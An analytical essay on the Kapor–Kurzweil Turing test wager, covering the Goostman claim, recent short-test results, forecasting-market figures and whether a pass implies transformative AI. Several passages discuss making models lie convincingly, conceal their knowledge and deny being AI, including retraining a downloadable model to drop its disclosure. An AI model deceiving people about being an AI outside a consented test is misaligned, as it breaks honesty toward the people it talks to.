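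The most obvious gap between existing tests and those required by the wager and Barnett's question is length. Nobody seems to have published a pass in a test of an hour or more, and Jones and Bergen suggest such tests for future research. If GPT-5 kept up its 59 per cent rate for two hours against each of three confederates, it would pass about seven wager trials in ten. If its rate fell to 42 per cent, as in the rough extrapolation above, it would pass about four in ten. Both figures assume independent judges and a standard model of how people rank candidates. So even if the rate fell substantially in longer tests, Kurzweil would have a reasonable chance in a single trial, unless the committee also picked very good judges.

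The confederates may matter more than people expect. Jones and Bergen's participants tried to convince the judges, but they received course credit or a payment just for taking part, with no bonus for winning and no practice with feedback. These ordinary people lost to GPT-4.5 nearly three times out of four, which suggests that they weren't very good at seeming human. An expert confederate who had read the transcripts would know that being direct and admitting ignorance convince judges, and that a dull answer can make a person seem like a machine.

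Jones and Bergen quote Brian Christian, a writer who was once a confederate in a Turing-test contest. He predicted that the year after a machine first passed the test would be "the one to watch", because people would then have to work harder at being human. Barnett's test would be the first to require that effort from everyone on the human side.

Pictures and sound have barely been tried in Turing tests. Jones and Bergen's games were text only. Zhang and colleagues did include images, and judges were only a little better than chance at telling a machine's caption or list of objects from a person's, but each answer stood alone. It is much harder for a machine to send a photograph of "its kitchen" on request and then answer questions about what is on the shelf, and any error would contradict something the judge has already seen.

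There also seems to be no published Turing test of a model from 2026, and even Zhao and colleagues used nothing newer than GPT-5. Their comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggests that later models do better, but Zhang and colleagues found that a model's skill at imitation had very little to do with its scores on conventional benchmarks, and GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA. A newer model with a carefully written persona would probably match GPT-5 over 15 minutes. How it would do against a prepared expert over two hours is much harder to predict, because no model has a published result under those conditions.

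## Who can declare a pass

To settle a bet on the Turing test, somebody has to organise the test, pay for it and certify the result, and hardly anyone has that job. Until somebody does this, the bet stays unsettled, even if a model could pass as human through two hours of questioning by a prepared expert. Anybody can announce a pass, though, and one British university did so years before the current language models existed.

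### Eugene Goostman, 2014

In June 2014, on the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran a contest at the Royal Society in London for the University of Reading. Thirty judges tested five programs. The university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) reports that each judge took part in five tests, typing to a program and a person at the same time for five minutes, which made 300 conversations. One program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. Ten of the 30 judges (33 per cent) took it for human, and the university declared that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

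Under the university's pass rule, judges had to mistake the machine for a human more than 30 per cent of the time, a threshold derived from the 70 per cent figure in Turing's forecast. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan, a professor there, objected that Turing had never set 30 per cent as a pass mark and would have wanted much longer conversations before anyone spoke of human-level AI. Shanahan added that even if the rule were valid, Goostman would not have been the first to pass. In 1972 PARRY, a program that imitated a person with schizophrenia, fooled 48 per cent of the psychiatrists who talked to it.

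Goostman passed by a single judge. It fooled ten of the 30, and nine would have been exactly 30 per cent, when the rule required more. The same program had reached 29 per cent at a contest in 2012. A program that fools a quarter of all judges on average has about a 20 per cent chance of fooling at least ten out of 30, so the result is weak evidence that Goostman's true success rate exceeded even the university's own threshold.

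The organisers let judges raise any topic and had John Barnden, a former head of the British AI society, adjudicate independently. But an adjudicator can only confirm that ten judges gave a certain answer, and whether ten was enough depended on the pass rule.

People around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet 15 years early, but two days after the announcement he turned the congratulations down. He argued that playing a child with imperfect English in effect restricts the conversation, and that a program can easily fool naive judges in five minutes. He also published his own conversation with Goostman. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, the program replied that it had forgotten the number. Later it said he had not told it where he lived, although he had.

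Kurzweil had expected early claims like this one. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk them, and that a machine would have crossed the real threshold long before most people agreed that it had. *How hard should the Turing test be?* records that Kapor also rejected the claim, so the two men did not disagree about it. Kurzweil could not have collected the money anyway, because the wager requires a session under its own committee.

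The organisers, Warwick and Shah, later claimed less. Their paper *Can machines think?* discusses transcripts from the event in which the machine fooled the judge, and it counts a judge as fooled if they "could not say for certain" which candidate was which. The wager is stricter because it requires the judge to call the machine human. Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot Eugene duped the judges* attributes the deception to Goostman's light-hearted, idiosyncratic replies and its humanlike errors.

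Asked in an interview for *Turing's Imitation Game* (Cambridge University Press, 2016) whether a machine had passed the test, Shah said, "No, not in the sense that Turing would have envisaged". She recalled that judges who had guessed wrong sometimes asked whether the organisers had told the humans to act like machines. The organisers had told the humans only to be themselves, which is less than an adversarial test requires of its human participants.

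### The headlines of 2025 and 2026

Jones and Bergen titled their March 2025 preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, published in May 2026, has a more modest title, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The press preferred the original claim. Rao's (2026) article in the magazine The Week quoted the finding that newer models can "effectively imitate people in short interactions", but its headline, *AI has passed the Turing test*, left out the word "short".

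Traders on *AGI When?* disagreed about the preprint. One called it strong evidence that AI could already pass the full test or would very soon, even though the games lasted only five minutes. Another, who had tried the game online, wasn't impressed by the participants, because a judge who is wrong more than half the time would do better to pick at random. That is true, but judges would have a reason to pick at random only if they realised that their instincts were misleading them.

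Rapaport describes three camps: those who think language models have passed the test and are therefore showing signs of intelligence, those who think they have passed without being intelligent, and those who think they have not passed. He attributes much of the disagreement to differences between judges. A "credulous" judge has a friendly conversation and doesn't notice, or doesn't care, that the other party is a machine. An "incredulous" judge is an expert who probes aggressively. Rapaport thinks language models have passed with the credulous public but not with the incredulous experts. He counts anyone who accepts an AI-written answer from a search engine as an unwitting judge.

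Rapaport's incredulous judges want something that the bets don't require. He lists 18 things they might demand, such as making plans of one's own, revising beliefs and caring about truth. These judges compare the machine with an ideally intelligent human, a standard by which quite a few real people would do badly. The wager and Barnett's question compare the machine with actual confederates, and a judge could be sure that language models lack intelligence and still be unable to say which candidate is the model. Rapaport's more useful suggestion for bettors is to ask whether any system has consistently passed many such tests before many judges. That would be a sensible meaning for "reliably" in the composite questions.

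Boyd-Graber denies in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Maryland textbook, that any machine has passed the Turing test. He thinks a legitimate test needs a skilled judge, an unrestricted choice of topics, and participants who know they are playing the game. The psychiatrists who judged PARRY were experts, but they could not probe freely because doctors don't ask questions that might harm a patient. Google Duplex, which phones restaurants to book tables, fooled workers who did not know they were judging anything.

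One of Boyd-Graber's cases is Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation board game Diplomacy. Meta reported that opponents rarely suspected a machine, and people online began to talk of a Turing test. But nobody had told those opponents that a machine might be playing. When Boyd-Graber's student Joy Wongkamjan and her colleagues studied Cicero across two dozen games and more than 200 hours of human play, they found that people could reliably detect it and trusted it less than they trusted human players, although it lied less than the humans did.

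Jones and Bergen's experiments, which the chapter does not discuss, meet two of its conditions, since the judges could ask anything and knew that one candidate was a machine. They do not meet the condition that judges be skilled, since most of the judges made small talk. Many of Goostman's judges, who included an actor and a member of the House of Lords, were not skilled either. So Boyd-Graber's case against the 2025 result depends on the judges' lack of skill.

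### Nobody has to run a long test

The Loebner Prize has ended, and no other permanent body seems to run long adversarial tests. Boyd-Graber says few people run Turing tests now. He wants to turn them into a public game in which judges learn from experience and companies selling AI have to show what it can do. That would produce better judges, but an entertaining game would probably not include two-hour interviews.

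Cost is a modest obstacle to running the test. A three-trial session of the wager takes 126 hours of the judges' and confederates' time, so their fees alone would exceed the $20,000 at stake if they charged more than about $160 an hour. A test on Barnett's terms with ten judges and five confederates would take 220 hours of their time if each judge spent two separate hours with each candidate. At $200 an hour for experts, it would cost $44,000.

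An AI company could easily afford to run a long test but would have little reason to. Jones described the Turing test to the press as a "game about lying for the models" and said that they seem to be really good at it. Warwick made a similar point in 2014, when he called Goostman's success a wake-up call about cybercrime. A company that wants customers and regulators to trust its models would be unlikely to pay experts to certify that they are very good at lying. Academics have better reasons to run a long test, because they can publish the result either way, but they would need a grant and access to a suitable model.

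### Models that admit to being AI

An ordinary commercial chatbot fails the Turing test as soon as a judge asks whether it is an AI, because its developers have trained it to say yes. They have also trained it to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and see whether the candidate replies with a polite lecture. Most people would also refuse, but they would sound puzzled or alarmed, or say they had no idea.

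In short tests, a persona prompt has been enough to make an AI lie convincingly, although one trader on *AGI When?* doubts that anyone will ever train an AI to lie as well as the test requires. It is less clear that a prompt would be enough for a two-hour test, in which an expert can return to the same suspicion repeatedly. If a commercial model did drop its character, an outside team could retrain a downloadable model such as LLaMa-3.1. The team would not need a developer's cooperation, and no company could withdraw the model during preparations.

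Disclosure laws are probably a smaller problem. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. The rule is meant to protect people who might not realise it, whereas the judges in a Turing test have agreed to take part and know that a machine may be among the candidates. A cautious company might still decide against taking even a small legal risk for somebody else's bet.

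### Models that know too much

A machine can also reveal itself by answering too fast or knowing too much. Adding a delay fixes the speed, but ignorance is harder to fake because it has to fit the person the machine pretends to be. Someone who claims to be a nurse should know what an ordinary drug does and probably not know how to prove a theorem. An expert with two hours could ask about many subjects at several levels of difficulty and look for a pattern of knowledge that no real nurse would have.

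Developers have used young characters to make a program's answers plausible since before language models. In 2014, Goostman posed as a boy. Vladimir Veselov, one of its creators, said that the program could claim to know anything, but that its age made it "perfectly reasonable" that it didn't know everything. Jones and Bergen's prompt also gives the model a young persona, an introvert who uses slang, but this persona serves as an excuse for the model not showing what it can do.

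### Should such a failure count?

Under the wager's wording, the computer fails a trial if two judges call it a machine, whether it talked nonsense, said it was a machine, or explained organic chemistry perfectly. The same is true of Barnett's long test, which is meant to require skill at deception.

*AGI When?* instead requires a system that is "capable of passing". A model that would pass with the right prompt arguably has that ability even if it usually tells the truth. If someone would first have to retrain it, the capable system doesn't exist yet, though building it might take only a few weeks. The market's draft criteria don't cover this case.

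The wager's purpose is less clear than its wording. Its rules describe the test as a way to detect human-level intelligence, but a machine that fails because it knows too much may still be intelligent. One trader recalls someone arguing that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he won because the machine was not "dumb enough". The trader disagrees. Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a person precisely, and Turing knew that his game was biased against the machine. On this view, the bias is deliberate because it removes all doubt about a machine that passes anyway.

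The trader is right about Kapor's essay, but it matters whether anyone has prepared the machine to imitate a person. If nobody has, its admitting to being a machine or showing too much knowledge is almost no evidence of what it could do. If a team has spent months preparing it and it still misjudges what a nurse would know, it has failed to understand people, which is close to what Kapor predicted. That failure should count under both the wording and the purpose of the bet, whereas a failure caused only by typing too fast would give his prediction little support.

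### Settling a bet without a test

Forecasters also need to know what happens if nobody runs a test. The answer varies a good deal between criteria.

| Criterion | Outcome if nobody runs a test |
|---|---|
| Kapor–Kurzweil wager | Kapor wins at the end of 2029, unless he has conceded |
| Barnett's question on the wager | Presumably resolves NO |
| Manifold's market on who wins the wager | Follows the Long Now Foundation's announcement |
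| Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test | Stays open, until 2100 if necessary |
| *AGI When?* | Can resolve on the view that some system would pass |
| The two composite questions on general AI | A credible statement from the developers or a committee's vote can be enough |

A concession would be the simplest way to end the wager early. When Ted Seides conceded to Warren Buffett, he could see from the index fund's returns that he was losing, but Kapor has no such number. He would have to be persuaded by his own conversations with a well-prepared model or by a published long test. A pass on Barnett's terms would probably be the most persuasive. Kurzweil has almost no reason to concede before the deadline, because losing later costs him nothing extra. One trader, who thinks a concession is the most likely outcome, expects that "Hell would break loose on prediction markets" because traders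 would argue about whether it counts as a pass.

The two men could also amend the rules by mutual agreement, for instance to accept somebody else's test if a full session wasn't feasible. By then, each would probably know which of them the change would help.

There is also a small risk that Long Bets will no longer exist to announce a winner. Gwern reports that its website was effectively unusable for several years and recommends winding the project down. Under the rules of Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test*, an equivalent test can count if Long Bets no longer exists, and the moderators may decide by consensus or cancel the market if the answer is ambiguous. Traders are therefore partly betting on what a few moderators will consider equivalent.

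### Whom the obstacles favour

Under the wager's terms, Kapor wins unless a computer passes a session before the end of 2029. Every obstacle therefore helps him, including those unrelated to AI's capabilities. He wins if developers' training keeps the models honest, if nobody teaches one to hide its knowledge, or if nobody calls a session. This is the strongest part of the traders' case that Kurzweil should lose.

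Kurzweil has a good answer, however, because the rules let whoever calls a session provide the computer. His side has about three years, until the final session in 2029, to build a system solely to pass. This would take more work than writing a persona prompt for a five-minute game, because the team would need to rehearse two-hour interviews with good judges and fix whatever gave the machine away. But it would not require a scientific breakthrough if the underlying model is capable enough.

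Kapor's representative on the committee might object that using such a system is cheating. The committee's main duty in writing the detailed procedures is to prevent cheating, and Turing regarded special preparation as cheating. The objection would probably fail, because under the rules the computer is meant to respond in as human a way as possible, and no machine will do that unless somebody has prepared it. Delay is a more serious danger for Kurzweil, because the rules don't require anyone to call the final session. His side would be wise to call it early enough in 2029 to leave time for arguments about the procedures.

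## What the forecasts have said and why they moved

Forecasts of when a machine will first pass the Turing test depend partly on when somebody will hold a suitable test, so they can change even if forecasters' views of the machines don't. Forecast dates had already moved years earlier by the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Several have since moved later, although language models have become much better at passing for human. Forecasting sites revise their figures constantly, so each figure below has the date of the copy it comes from.

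### Before GPT-4

In February 2021, the community median for the four-condition question now labelled "weakly general AI" was 2036, but the forecasters were very unsure. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that they put half the probability between 2029 and 2059 and a tenth more than a century away. By 31 October 2022 the median was 2028, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Six years of that eight-year shift came in 2022 alone, when forecasters were reacting to image generators such as DALL-E 2 and to Gato, a single model that could do many kinds of task. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the biggest move happened before most people had talked to a modern chatbot.

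Hadshar wrote the post with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) made predictions and tried to persuade one another. One question was about the date of "advanced AI", defined by roughly the same conditions as Metaculus' harder list, including the two-hour adversarial Turing test, but with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model Ferrari. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 per cent interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, as was the median of the nine AI specialists who answered.

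Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* made these numbers better known, but it gives 2045 for the experts and describes the question as only about a Turing test, although neither group gave a date for the Turing test alone. Some participants thought the Turing condition could be met much sooner than the whole list. Hadshar quotes a team that thought this was possible within a decade if language models kept improving at their recent rate.

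On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weakly general list and 2040 for the harder list. The tournament's list is between the two in difficulty, so Metaculus users would presumably have given it a date at least twenty years earlier than the superforecasters did. Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret the field's history. Some participants cited Kurzweil's past mistakes to argue for a late date, while others cited Kurzweil and Metaculus to argue for an early one. The crowds were therefore partly copying each other, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

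The superforecasters' date now looks too late. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later check of 38 resolved questions, found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many colleagues suspected the recent advances were just more hype. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. Still, the resolved questions cover matters such as exam scores, so they are only indirect evidence that 2060 is too late for the whole list.

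In January 2023, two months before GPT-4 was released, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test. The machine had to compete with a person from the top 5 per cent who could consult experts, and half the judges had to rate it as more human than a third of the confederates. The group gave this a 31 per cent chance by 2030, 63 per cent by 2050 and 81 per cent by 2100, which suggests a median of around 2040.

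### Since GPT-4

The Manifold values in the table come from mirror copies of its site, so their dates are approximate. The November price for the wager appears on the page for Manifold's market *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. The July 2026 values come from Metaculus' own list of AGI questions.

| Question | Date of copy | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | February 2021 | 2036 |
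| | 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
| | August 2025 | April 2027 |
| | 26 July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | 31 October 2022 | 2040 |
| | 26 July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Long adversarial test, Metaculus | 22 February 2025 | December 2028 |
| Long adversarial test, Metaculus | 17 October 2025 | May 2029 |
| Wager passed before 2030, Metaculus | 17 October 2025 | 85% |
| Kurzweil wins the wager, Manifold | 13 July 2025 | 60% |
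| Wager passed by the end of 2029, Manifold | 24 November 2025 | 52% |
| Expected year, *AGI When?* | 8 April 2025 | 2031 |
| Expected year, *AGI When?* | 18 May 2025 | 2034 |
| Expected year, *AGI When?* | 7 March 2026 | 2038 |
| Expected year, *AGI When?* | 9 May 2026 | 2046 |

Another mirror of *AGI When?* from 7 March 2026 shows 2036 instead of 2038. A copy stored in December 2025 shows 2032, but its content is clearly older than that. Its trading volume is a third lower than in April 2025, and its users discuss OpenAI's o1 model as news, so the 2032 figure probably dates from late 2024.

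The Metaculus changes since GPT-4 are small compared with the uncertainty. In February 2025, the middle half of the forecast for the adversarial test ran from May 2026 to August 2033, a span of about seven years, and the median then moved by five months. The median for weakly general AI was 2028 in October 2022, when that was about six years away, and was 2028 again in July 2026, when it was about two years away. It is puzzling that so much good news about the models has not brought the dates forward.

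### Waiting makes a median later

The median date in a forecast moves later as time passes without the event, even if nobody learns anything else. Suppose a forecaster gave a probability *p* that a machine would pass the test by today, and none has. The forecaster has to remove that probability and scale up the rest to total 1. The new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a pass a probability of (1 + *p*)/2.

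In February 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25 per cent chance of a pass in the long adversarial test by May 2026, 50 per cent by December 2028 and 75 per cent by August 2033. It is therefore a modest assumption that they gave 5 per cent to a pass by October 2025. If they did, and no pass had occurred by then, the median should have moved to the date at which the old forecast reached 52.5 per cent. That date is five or six months after December 2028 if the probability is spread evenly between then and August 2033. The median actually moved by five months, so it could have moved this far without anyone losing confidence in the models.

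The median date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later in only 11 months. The passing of those months without such an AI could also explain this shift. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away, so users may well have given a quarter of their probability to the next 11 months. Ruling out those months would move the median to the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5 per cent chance, which could easily be more than a year after the old median.

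This effect will continue as long as nobody publishes a pass. Someone who accepted the October 2025 forecast for the adversarial test and had since learned only that no pass had appeared should have had a median of about 2031 by October 2026.

Waiting has this effect whether the models are failing or nobody is testing them. Nobody seems to have held a long test, so the absence of a pass mostly reflects what organisers have done. Metaculus users may be allowing for this. Their October 2025 forecast for Barnett's adversarial test implies about a 54 per cent chance of a pass before 2030, but they gave the wager 85 per cent by the same deadline, even though its pass rule is much harder on a perfect imitator. The wager has a final session in 2029, whereas nobody is obliged to run Barnett's test by any date. The gap could also reflect Barnett's use of expert judges, or the number of forecasters,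 which was 525 for the wager and only 175 for Barnett's test.

Even so, 85 per cent is hard to defend. The remaining 15 per cent has to cover the chances that the machine isn't good enough, that nobody calls a session, and that the committee combines the trials so strictly that even a perfect imitator would probably fail. Manifold's prices of 52 to 60 per cent seem more reasonable. The chance that Kapor concedes can't explain why Manifold is lower than Metaculus, since it should only raise Manifold's price.

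### Why the expected year reached 2046

*AGI When?* displays an average year, which can be well after the median. One trader added up the prices for 2025 to 2029 and got 62 per cent, so the median was 2029 at the latest, but the displayed average was 2031. The remaining 38 per cent of the probability must have had an average year of about 2037.

*Forecasting AGI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, defends a forecast in which the probability that AGI has arrived rises fast until 2029 and slowly afterwards. If AGI takes longer than that, the problem may be harder than people expected, and governments will have had more time to regulate or even agree on a pause. With such a long tail, each early year that passes without AGI pushes the average arrival date back, because part of that year's probability moves to years a decade or more later.

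The averaging explains a difference of two or three years, but not an average as late as 2046. Traders treat 2049 as the last possible year, so if they put half the probability on a pass by 2035, the average could not be later than 2042. An average of 2046 requires a median in the 2040s and less than a fifth of the probability on a pass before 2030. Yet in November 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 52 per cent chance that an AI would pass the wager's test by the end of 2029, and such a pass would presumably resolve *AGI When?* too.

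Thin trading is a more likely cause. Between the copies of April and May 2025, the expected year moved from 2031 to 2034 while the recorded volume rose from 970,000 to 980,000 tokens. That increase is about ten times what Manifold gives each new user. The volume was 1.1 million in both March and May 2026, so trading between those months must have totaled less than about 100,000 tokens, yet the expected year moved by eight or ten years. A trader had complained much earlier that one person could swing the average if nobody was ready to trade against them, and that 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044. About 1,100 people have traded in the market, but few can be watching it closely.

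A trader who thinks 2046 is absurd also has little reason to bet against it, since the profit is in play money and may take years to arrive. The mirror could even be showing the wrong number. Anyone quoting 2046 should check it on Manifold first, and should not present it as a considered forecast of AGI.

### The Turing condition, small crowds and doubts about the models

Forecasters on the composite questions are more likely to be waiting for someone to show one unified system doing everything on the list, including the Atari game, than for better imitators. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued in May 2023 that the Turing condition is the hardest to meet, which could also explain the drift in these questions. But GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have since done at least as well as people in short games, and those results should have brought the date forward if forecasters had been waiting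 mainly for better imitators. Slow progress on the Turing condition also can't explain why the date for the adversarial test slipped, since that question has no other conditions.

Small crowds probably matter less on Metaculus than on Manifold. The question on the adversarial test gained four forecasters between February and October 2025, and Barnett's question on the wager gained one between 19 September and 30 October. People who never return to a question don't respond to news, so inattention can explain why Jones and Bergen's results had so little effect, but it doesn't by itself make a forecast date later. It is also a poor explanation for the weakly general question, which had about 1,800 forecasters by July 2026.

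Some people have become more doubtful about the models. On *AGI When?*, one trader bet on a later year after seeing an advertisement for Microsoft's Copilot assistant that they thought still failed to show a use for the technology. Another had written that a GPT-5 that did not feel like a leap would set their timeline back "a couple years". GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, and many users found it less of a leap than they had hoped. If their disappointment had changed many forecasts, the wager's price should have fallen most, because its deadline is fixed. That price on Manifold was 58 per cent in April, 60 per cent in July and 52 per cent in November, which suggests at most a mild loss of confidence, and the July and November prices come from different markets.

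A larger crowd has become much more confident over a longer period. Metaculus has a question on whether a machine will match human scientists by 2040 in a contest where experts interview both by text. One of the tournament's teams recorded a 60 per cent chance in 2022. By October 2025 it was 96 per cent, with about 2,700 forecasters. A delay of a year or two would not show up in a forecast for 2040, but the rise suggests that the crowd has not lost faith in the technology.

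The passage of time probably explains most of the drift on Metaculus, and a few trades probably explain most of the jump on Manifold. Better questions could test this. One is whether anyone will hold a two-hour adversarial test before 2030, whatever the result. Another is how likely the machine would be to pass if such a test took place in a given year. If that probability rose while the forecast date of the first pass moved later, doubts about the models could not explain the delay. For the composite questions, forecasting a separate date for each condition would show which one is delaying the overall forecast.

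Metaculus and Manifold already have the data to settle how inattentive forecasters affect their forecasts. Metaculus could calculate the median using only people who had updated in the past three months, and Manifold could show the median beside the average. The most informative evidence would come from running a long test with expert judges and a well-prepared model. If the judges easily exposed the model, forecasters would have a good reason to move their dates later. The passage of time alone is not a good reason to do so.

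### What forecasters seem to think a pass means

On 30 October 2025, Metaculus users gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI would pass the wager's test before 2030. They gave only a 13 per cent chance that, by the same deadline, an AI would turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The September copy of Barnett's question shows 85 and 12 per cent. The October figures imply that, if a machine passes the test by the deadline, the chance that an AI also makes the money in time is at most about 15 per cent (13 divided by 85).

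The forecast could be low even if a pass would mark AGI, because hardly any human could make a tenfold return in a few months, and a machine that only equalled an ordinary person would fail. A pass also requires somebody to give an AI the money and let it try. Only 65 people had made a forecast. The low number therefore shows that these users don't expect exceptional commercial skill by 2030, not that they think a pass would mean little.

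Another Metaculus question suggests that passing a Turing test would be a strong sign that AGI was near. In October 2025, 41 forecasters expected AGI about 1.3 years after a machine passed the "silver" Turing test, with a middle range of 1.1 to 2.8 years. The silver test is easier than the wager's, so a machine should pass it earlier. In August 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI, which requires a silver-type pass, was April 2027. Adding 1.3 years gives AGI in August 2028, well over a year before the deadline for making the million dollars. It would be odd to expect AGI that soon and still be 87 per cent sure that no AI would make the money in time, unless AGI is no better at business than most people or nobody lets it try.

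The 1.3-year gap also doesn't fit Metaculus' other forecasts. In July 2026 the median dates for weakly general AI and for the first general AI system were more than four years apart. A silver-type pass can't come later than weakly general AI, so the gap between that pass and the first general AI system should be at least as long. (The difference between two medians isn't exactly the median gap, but it is unlikely to be off by three years.) One explanation is that the gap question dates from 2020, when Metaculus still used the label AGI for the four-condition list. If the 41 forecasters had that list in mind, they were estimating only how soon the exams and the Atari game would follow the Turing test, and 1.3 years would be unremarkable.

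Other people expect AGI to arrive before an AI passes the Turing test. Samotsvety conceded that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. A trader on *AGI When?* argued that a well-behaved AGI would be easy to detect, because developers train models to behave better than people, not to imitate them. Another replied that an AGI can, by definition, pass the test. These two traders could bet on different years even if they agreed about the technology.

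Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2060 a system would be able to pass the two-hour Turing test and meet the three other conditions. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly. They gave a 3.8 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070. They evidently thought a machine could pass the test and still be far from replacing workers. However, the survey did not reward accuracy, and some answers were inconsistent. The median chance of the same growth by 2100 was 3 per cent, when it should have been at least as high as the chance by 2070.

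## Whether a pass implies transformative capability

The superforecasters' answers make sense only if a machine could pass a two-hour Turing test and still be unable to replace most workers. Kurzweil thinks this is impossible because he believes only a machine with human-level intelligence could fool a good judge. It is hard to say who is right without an exact definition of transformative AI.

### What counts as transformative

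Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution* credits him with introducing this use of the word. The comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution leaves so much to judgment that he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

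- **Science:** it can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes widely credited as the main driver of such a transition.
- **Work:** it can perform the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs in the world, or for more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- **Direct effect:** it is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weapon.

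None of these requires the AI to seem human. Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term than AGI, so a system can qualify without consciousness, emotions or many ordinary human abilities. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up research as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Such a system might be very bad at casual conversation.

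Other writers define transformative AI differently. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defined it as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, which is close to the work condition. The definition explicitly included narrow systems, each built for its own task, as long as they reached that share together, so it didn't require a machine that can hold a conversation on any subject.

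The word "transformative" also misleads people about the size of the change. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition imagine something much smaller, probably because they have heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. By this standard, software that made every office 10% more productive would be very valuable but nowhere near transformative.

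Muehlhauser also separates the arrival of the technology from its effects. Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, but he did not necessarily expect its full impact by then, only that the impact might be more or less locked in. A Turing test can at best show an ability, so a pass should be compared with transformative capability, meaning the ability to meet the science or the work condition, whether or not anyone has used it.

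### The argument from a competent judge

In the essays that Kapor and Kurzweil published with their bet, Kurzweil gives the fullest argument that a pass would matter. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A judge can use written language to probe any part of human knowledge and experience.
2. No trick, and no method simpler than human-level intelligence, can survive such probing by a competent judge.
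3. A machine that passes therefore has human-level intelligence.
4. Once a machine has human-level intelligence, it will necessarily soar past people.
5. Machines far more capable than people will transform society.

Kurzweil expects a pass of the full Turing test to demonstrate general ability, because a conversation can jump from one domain to another. He contrasts this with "narrow" Turing tests, which cover a single domain. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose play Garry Kasparov found indistinguishable from that of a human master, although Deep Blue had no abilities outside chess.

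For the fourth step, Kurzweil relies on advantages that machines already have. In 2002 he said that electronic circuits ran at more than ten million times the speed of the brain's signalling, and that machines can instantly share what they have learned, whereas each person has to learn it from scratch. He barely argues for the fifth step, beyond calling the result "a formidable combination", but it is probably the easiest to accept.

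In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil suggests that a machine that passes the Turing test will already have surpassed people. Since it will have to hide much of what it can do to seem human, he concludes that machines at this level will be far better than the best humans in most fields.

Barnett's terms can be read as repairing the first two steps. Kurzweil assumes a competent judge, while Barnett requires experts and at least two hours of conversation. In that time a judge could ask candidates to find the bug in a short program, learn an invented game and play it, spot the gap in a proof, or criticise a plan and then defend it. The judge can set almost any short task that fits into text. If a machine could do all this as well as the human candidates, it would no longer be plausible that it had only learned to chat.

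### The argument from substitution

Jones and Bergen offer a different reason to care about a pass, one that does not depend on whether the machine is intelligent. They describe the Turing test as a measure of substitutability, or whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. A system that can do this could take over the parts of people's jobs that consist of talking to others. They limit this claim to roles that need only short conversations, the kind they tested.

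This argument requires the test to show much less than Kurzweil's does. It needs no theory of intelligence, and a five-minute pass is direct evidence for it because many real exchanges with strangers last about five minutes. But its conclusion is also much weaker. Short conversations with strangers account for far less than half the world's wages, so a machine could take over all of them and still be far from meeting Karnofsky's work condition.

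Replacing people unnoticed is also different from replacing them at work. A company that automates its help desk knows it is using a machine, and a caller with a lost parcel mostly wants it found. The machine needs to find the right parcel and not promise refunds it can't give. Whether the caller can tell it is a machine is secondary. It could do the job perfectly while introducing itself as a machine, or fail at it while sounding like a charming human. Unnoticed substitution matters most where people specifically want a human, as in friendship or romance, and where somebody intends to deceive them.

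### Do judges probe?

Kurzweil's first step is about what a judge can do, but the judges in the five-minute games mostly made small talk and relied on writing style. A machine that passes with such judges has shown that it can write like a certain kind of person. Jones and Bergen accept this and call the test "not a direct test of intelligence". It directly measures how humanlike a machine seems. Intelligence was once the most obvious thing that machines lacked, but now that they have more of it, a judge is more likely to notice something else, such as an overly polite tone.

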